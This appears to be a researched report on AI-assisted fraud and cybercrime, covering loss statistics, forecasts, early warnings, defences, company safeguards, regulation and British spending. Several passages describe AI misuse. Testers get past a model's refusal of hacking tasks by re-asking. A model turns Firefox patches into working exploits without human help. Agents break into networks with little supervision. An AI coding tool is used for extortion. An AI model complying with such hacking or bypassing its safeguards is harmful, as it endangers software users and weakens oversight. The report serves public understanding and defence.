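The FBI argues that many investors fail to recognise AI, because AI was mentioned in connection with only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also reports that the totals may be too low. They probably are, but the gap does not prove it, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

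INTERPOL's figure for Africa is about 25 times as high. On 3 August 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" on the continent, based on survey data from 36 countries. The wording changed in news coverage. OCCRP wrote in *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026) that AI was "contributing to" these crimes, and Muncaster (2026) wrote of "AI-driven cybercrime" in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*.

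Neither the announcement nor Muncaster's account defines an AI-enabled crime. As in the ransomware surveys, one polished email may be enough to count. The police may also be unable to tell whether a crime involved AI, since INTERPOL called the AI readiness of law enforcement agencies "alarmingly low" in the same announcement. African cybercrime losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, but these totals don't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

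Forecasts of losses have a similar weakness. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, growth of 32 per cent a year. At that rate, losses would have been about $21 billion in 2025, very close to the FBI's total, but complaints that mention AI account for less than $1 billion of that total. The forecast could therefore come true mainly through frauds that have little to do with AI. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted in 2020 that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, but its figure includes lost productivity and damaged reputations, which nobody can measure precisely.

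### The smartphone virus, part by part

The virus in the 2009 press reports combined four abilities.

Of the parts of identity theft, *surveillance* needed AI least. Conventional spyware can read messages and record a screen, as PromptSpy does. Many impersonators don't need spyware, because their victims and the victims' employers have published enough information. Even in 2009, Bilge and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million complete profiles from two German social networks without infecting anyone's computer.

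Software can now do a shallow version of *learning about the victim*. The phishing tools of 2024 and 2026 read a handful of web pages and wrote a short profile. More material did not always help. In the university trial, the staff with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others, apparently in part because the models turned specific facts into vague paraphrase. The panel's chairs imagined a criminal program that studies one person for months, but nobody has publicly documented one.

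*Imitation* has advanced the most. The virus predicted in the 2009 article would copy the owner's voice from the phone and pose as the owner. Fraudsters can instead copy a voice from a recorded speech or a company video, and they also imitate faces, which the article did not mention. They usually pose as somebody the victim would obey, as the callers did in 2019 and 2024.

*Action without guidance* is the part of the scenario that has not yet come true. Research tools have chosen targets and sent messages on their own, and the one that Heiding and colleagues built could in principle adjust its approach after each success or failure. Agents have also broken into networks with little supervision. But in no publicly known fraud has a program picked a person, impersonated them and taken the money unaided. Taking the money may be the hardest step to automate, because somebody has to control the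 accounts that receive it, such as the five bank accounts that received Arup's $25.6 million.

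## What was done about the warning?

Researchers studied criminal uses of AI before such crimes became common, though few seem to have been responding to the panel. Companies and governments mostly acted after criminals had begun to use language models. Their measures work fairly well against people who rely on a commercial AI service, but much less well against people who run a downloaded model themselves.

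### The research the panel asked for

Some of the research was older than the panel. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described a system that learns each user's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when it changes. Her system combined user modelling with intrusion detection, two of the four areas the chairs recommended 22 years later. Banks had used neural networks to spot stolen payment cards since the early 1990s.

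Horvitz provides the clearest link between the panel and later work. In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), the online version of the memo for the Stanford study that grew out of the panel, he listed "Criminal uses of AI" among 18 topics and asked what people might do "proactively to thwart such criminal AI". The study's first report, in 2016, did not pursue that question far. Its chapter *Public Safety and Security* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues) is mostly about how police and security agencies could use AI.

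Milind Tambe, whose subgroup had produced the 2009 warning, co-wrote the report. His research treats security as a game in which an attacker watches the guards before choosing a target. From 2007, a program based on this idea scheduled police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. It varied them at random but favoured the most valuable targets, so that an observer could not find a gap to exploit. In 2018 Tambe and colleagues applied similar mathematics to computer break-ins, though not to fraud, to work out how a defender should disguise machines from an intruder who is scanning the network.

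In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) called their article a "natural continuation" of the panel's work and similar projects. They thought attackers would probably use machine learning, and suggested that defenders use it to detect intrusions, analyse malware and find flaws in programs. Nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter based on the article. But the article's passage on security is only three paragraphs long and does not mention fraud or impersonation.

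The fullest early study of the subject appeared in February 2018. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors based their main argument on cost. Spear phishing takes skilled labour, so the number of attacks depends on how many skilled people want to carry them out and how much time they have. If AI does the labour, more people can attack, each can attack more often, and victims who were not worth the trouble become worth it. The tailored emails in the German university trial, at about three cents each, are close to what they had in mind. They also expected some entirely new kinds of attack. They made four recommendations:

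- policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse;
- AI researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, and warn the people affected when they foresee harm;
- the field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security;
- a wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly gives advice about who should talk to whom, but it is more specific about publication. It suggests that researchers assess the risks before releasing their work, and that developers might let people use a powerful system without giving them a copy of it. AI companies later did both. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and there is no good evidence that the AAAI panel prompted it.

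### Defending with AI

The US defence research agency DARPA tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find flaws in widely used open-source software and write repairs without human help. In the final, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The contest is good evidence that AI can write repairs cheaply, but repairs give no protection until the people who run the software install them.

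Two British government pilots went further because they dealt with systems in daily use. AI helped find and fix over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Some of these may never have been useful to an attacker.

Fraud detection has a longer record. A bank's software learns what a customer's payments usually look like and holds any that don't fit. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. The method works best when a criminal makes the payment. In the Arup case a genuine employee made the transfers, so a check on the payer's identity would have found nothing wrong.

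Some defenders have tried impersonation themselves. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot with the voice of an elderly woman, which answers fraudsters' calls and chats about knitting and family. It kept some of them on the line for 40 minutes. A fraudster who is talking to Daisy cannot talk to a victim, but O2 did not show that Daisy reduced the number of people who lost money. The tactic also depends on the fraudster's time being scarce, so it has little effect on someone who has automated the conversation.

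### What AI companies do

AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests. They also scan conversations for signs of crime and close the accounts responsible. The AI Security Institute's fraud tests suggest that models refuse most straightforward requests. Companies often close accounts only after the damage is done, as in the Claude Code extortion case.

Companies also publish what they find. Microsoft and OpenAI did so in February 2024, when they blocked hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Much of what the public knows about criminal use of AI comes from reports like these, and other companies can use the details to look for the same attackers. But each company chooses what to publish and cannot report the cases it missed, so the reports are weak evidence of how common such crime is.

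In 2026 some companies began to withhold models that are very good at hacking. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. In June the US government was still debating how to release two later Anthropic models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Restricted access gives some defenders a head start, but it also keeps the model from organisations that were not selected.

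Nobody can enforce these measures on an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained that once a model is public, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's testers barely had to deal with safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

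The head start therefore lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the index of cybersecurity ability behind this estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, and the leading closed models had since reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It used different tests and earlier models, so the October figure does not mean that the gap has grown again.

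Restrictions on access can also be brief. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai let only selected security partners use its model GLM-5.3. By the autumn the model was widely available.

### Rules on impersonation and fraud

Prosecutors can charge a swindler who uses a voice clone with fraud under laws that predate AI. The newer rules mostly deal with automated calls, labels and compensation.

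In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so a robocall that uses one is generally illegal unless the person called has agreed to it. Shortly before the ruling, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC fined the political consultant behind those calls $6 million, though for disguising the caller's number rather than for using an AI voice, and a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so they could reject the 2024 ruling. It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a fraudster who talks live through voice-changing software.

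A separate rule from the Federal Trade Commission, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a business or a government agency, with or without AI. It lets the commission seek penalties and refunds in court. This helps only if investigators can find the fraudsters and their money, which is difficult when both are abroad.

The labelling rules in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose it, apart from people using it privately, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Makers of AI systems must also label synthetic audio, images and video with marks that software can detect, though older systems had a few extra months to comply. Criminals will ignore the duty to disclose. The hidden marks are more promising, because a commercial system adds them even if the user doesn't want them, but anyone running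 an open-weight model can switch them off.

Britain has done more to shift the loss from victims to banks. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending a payment within the country, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop the fraud. In the first three months, victims got back 86 per cent of the money lost in the cases covered. Usefully, nobody needs to prove that AI was involved. The rule does not protect large companies such as Arup, or anyone who sends money abroad.

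Other measures have not become law. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in November 2025, would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place new security and reporting duties on technology providers and essential services. It was still before Parliament in late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In October ministers proposed an amendment to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that further regulations and consultation would be needed. Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reported that a House of Lords committee thought the bill fell short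 of the security standards the country needs. Even a stronger version would do little for people defrauded with cloned voices, because the bill is about attacks on computer systems.

### Public spending in Britain

In October 2026 the British government made a series of commitments on AI and security. The first three in this list come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the other two from Poireault:

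- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute;
- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in defence, including a £25 million fund for British companies;
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents;
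- £24 million to strengthen public-sector defences with AI.

These add up to £314 million. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) reported more than £700 million, a figure that also includes support for British technology firms. It is too early for results. All five commitments are for testing AI or defending computer systems, not for preventing impersonation.

Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, is a much cheaper measure and may reach more of the organisations that are easy to break into. The government now pays 75 per cent of the cost for small and medium-sized businesses, so they pay £80 to £125 plus tax. To get the certificate, a business must install important security updates within 14 days.

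### Will AI favour attackers or defenders?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Barak (2026) argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing bugs. If AI makes programming almost free, they can do both. In the longer run, AI could help prove mathematically that complex programs behave as intended. Hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks day and night. Barak concedes that attackers may gain at first because they may adopt new tools sooner.

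Three security leaders were more worried in March 2026. Otto interviewed Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several technology companies, and Morgan Adamski, formerly of US Cyber Command, for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (2026). Stamos said that AI developers were holding thousands of bugs that they didn't have the capacity to check or fix. Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", because one attacker can create work for millions of defenders. Mandia and Stamos now work for security companies, which benefit from alarm, and Barak works for a company that sells the AI.

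The two predictions can both be right, since Barak is mostly thinking of a later period. He assumes that AI will speed up the whole repair process, including installation, while the security leaders assume that people will remain the bottleneck for the next few years.

Recent experiments with the Firefox browser support the security leaders. When developers publish a repair, they also show attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 turned repairs that had not yet reached Firefox's users into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each and with no human help. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median of 19 days between publication and release to users for 18 Firefox repairs. That is fast for the industry, since businesses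 often take weeks or months to fix their own systems.

The kind of agent Barak imagines could remove much of the delay inside a business, but it could not have helped Firefox's users during those 19 days, because they had no update to install. Only the developer could have protected them, by releasing the repair sooner or keeping it private until release. An agent also cannot update the old systems that Horne of the NCSC complained about if their makers have stopped issuing repairs.

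The security leaders' assumption has weaknesses too. DARPA's contest and the British pilots show that AI can speed up repair as well as discovery, so the backlog Stamos described need not keep growing. A wave of serious flaws in October 2026, which some called "Black October", tested this. The NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notices and alerts about one group of flaws alone, and emergency teams were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were rushing to fix things. The episode fits the forecast of a hard couple of years, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage afterwards.

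Faster repair would also do little about impersonation. Barak lists people's tendency to fall for deception as one cause of insecurity, and hopes that people and AI systems will catch each other's mistakes. For now, a company worried about voice cloning can do more by changing how it approves payments, such as by having staff call the boss back on a number they already have.
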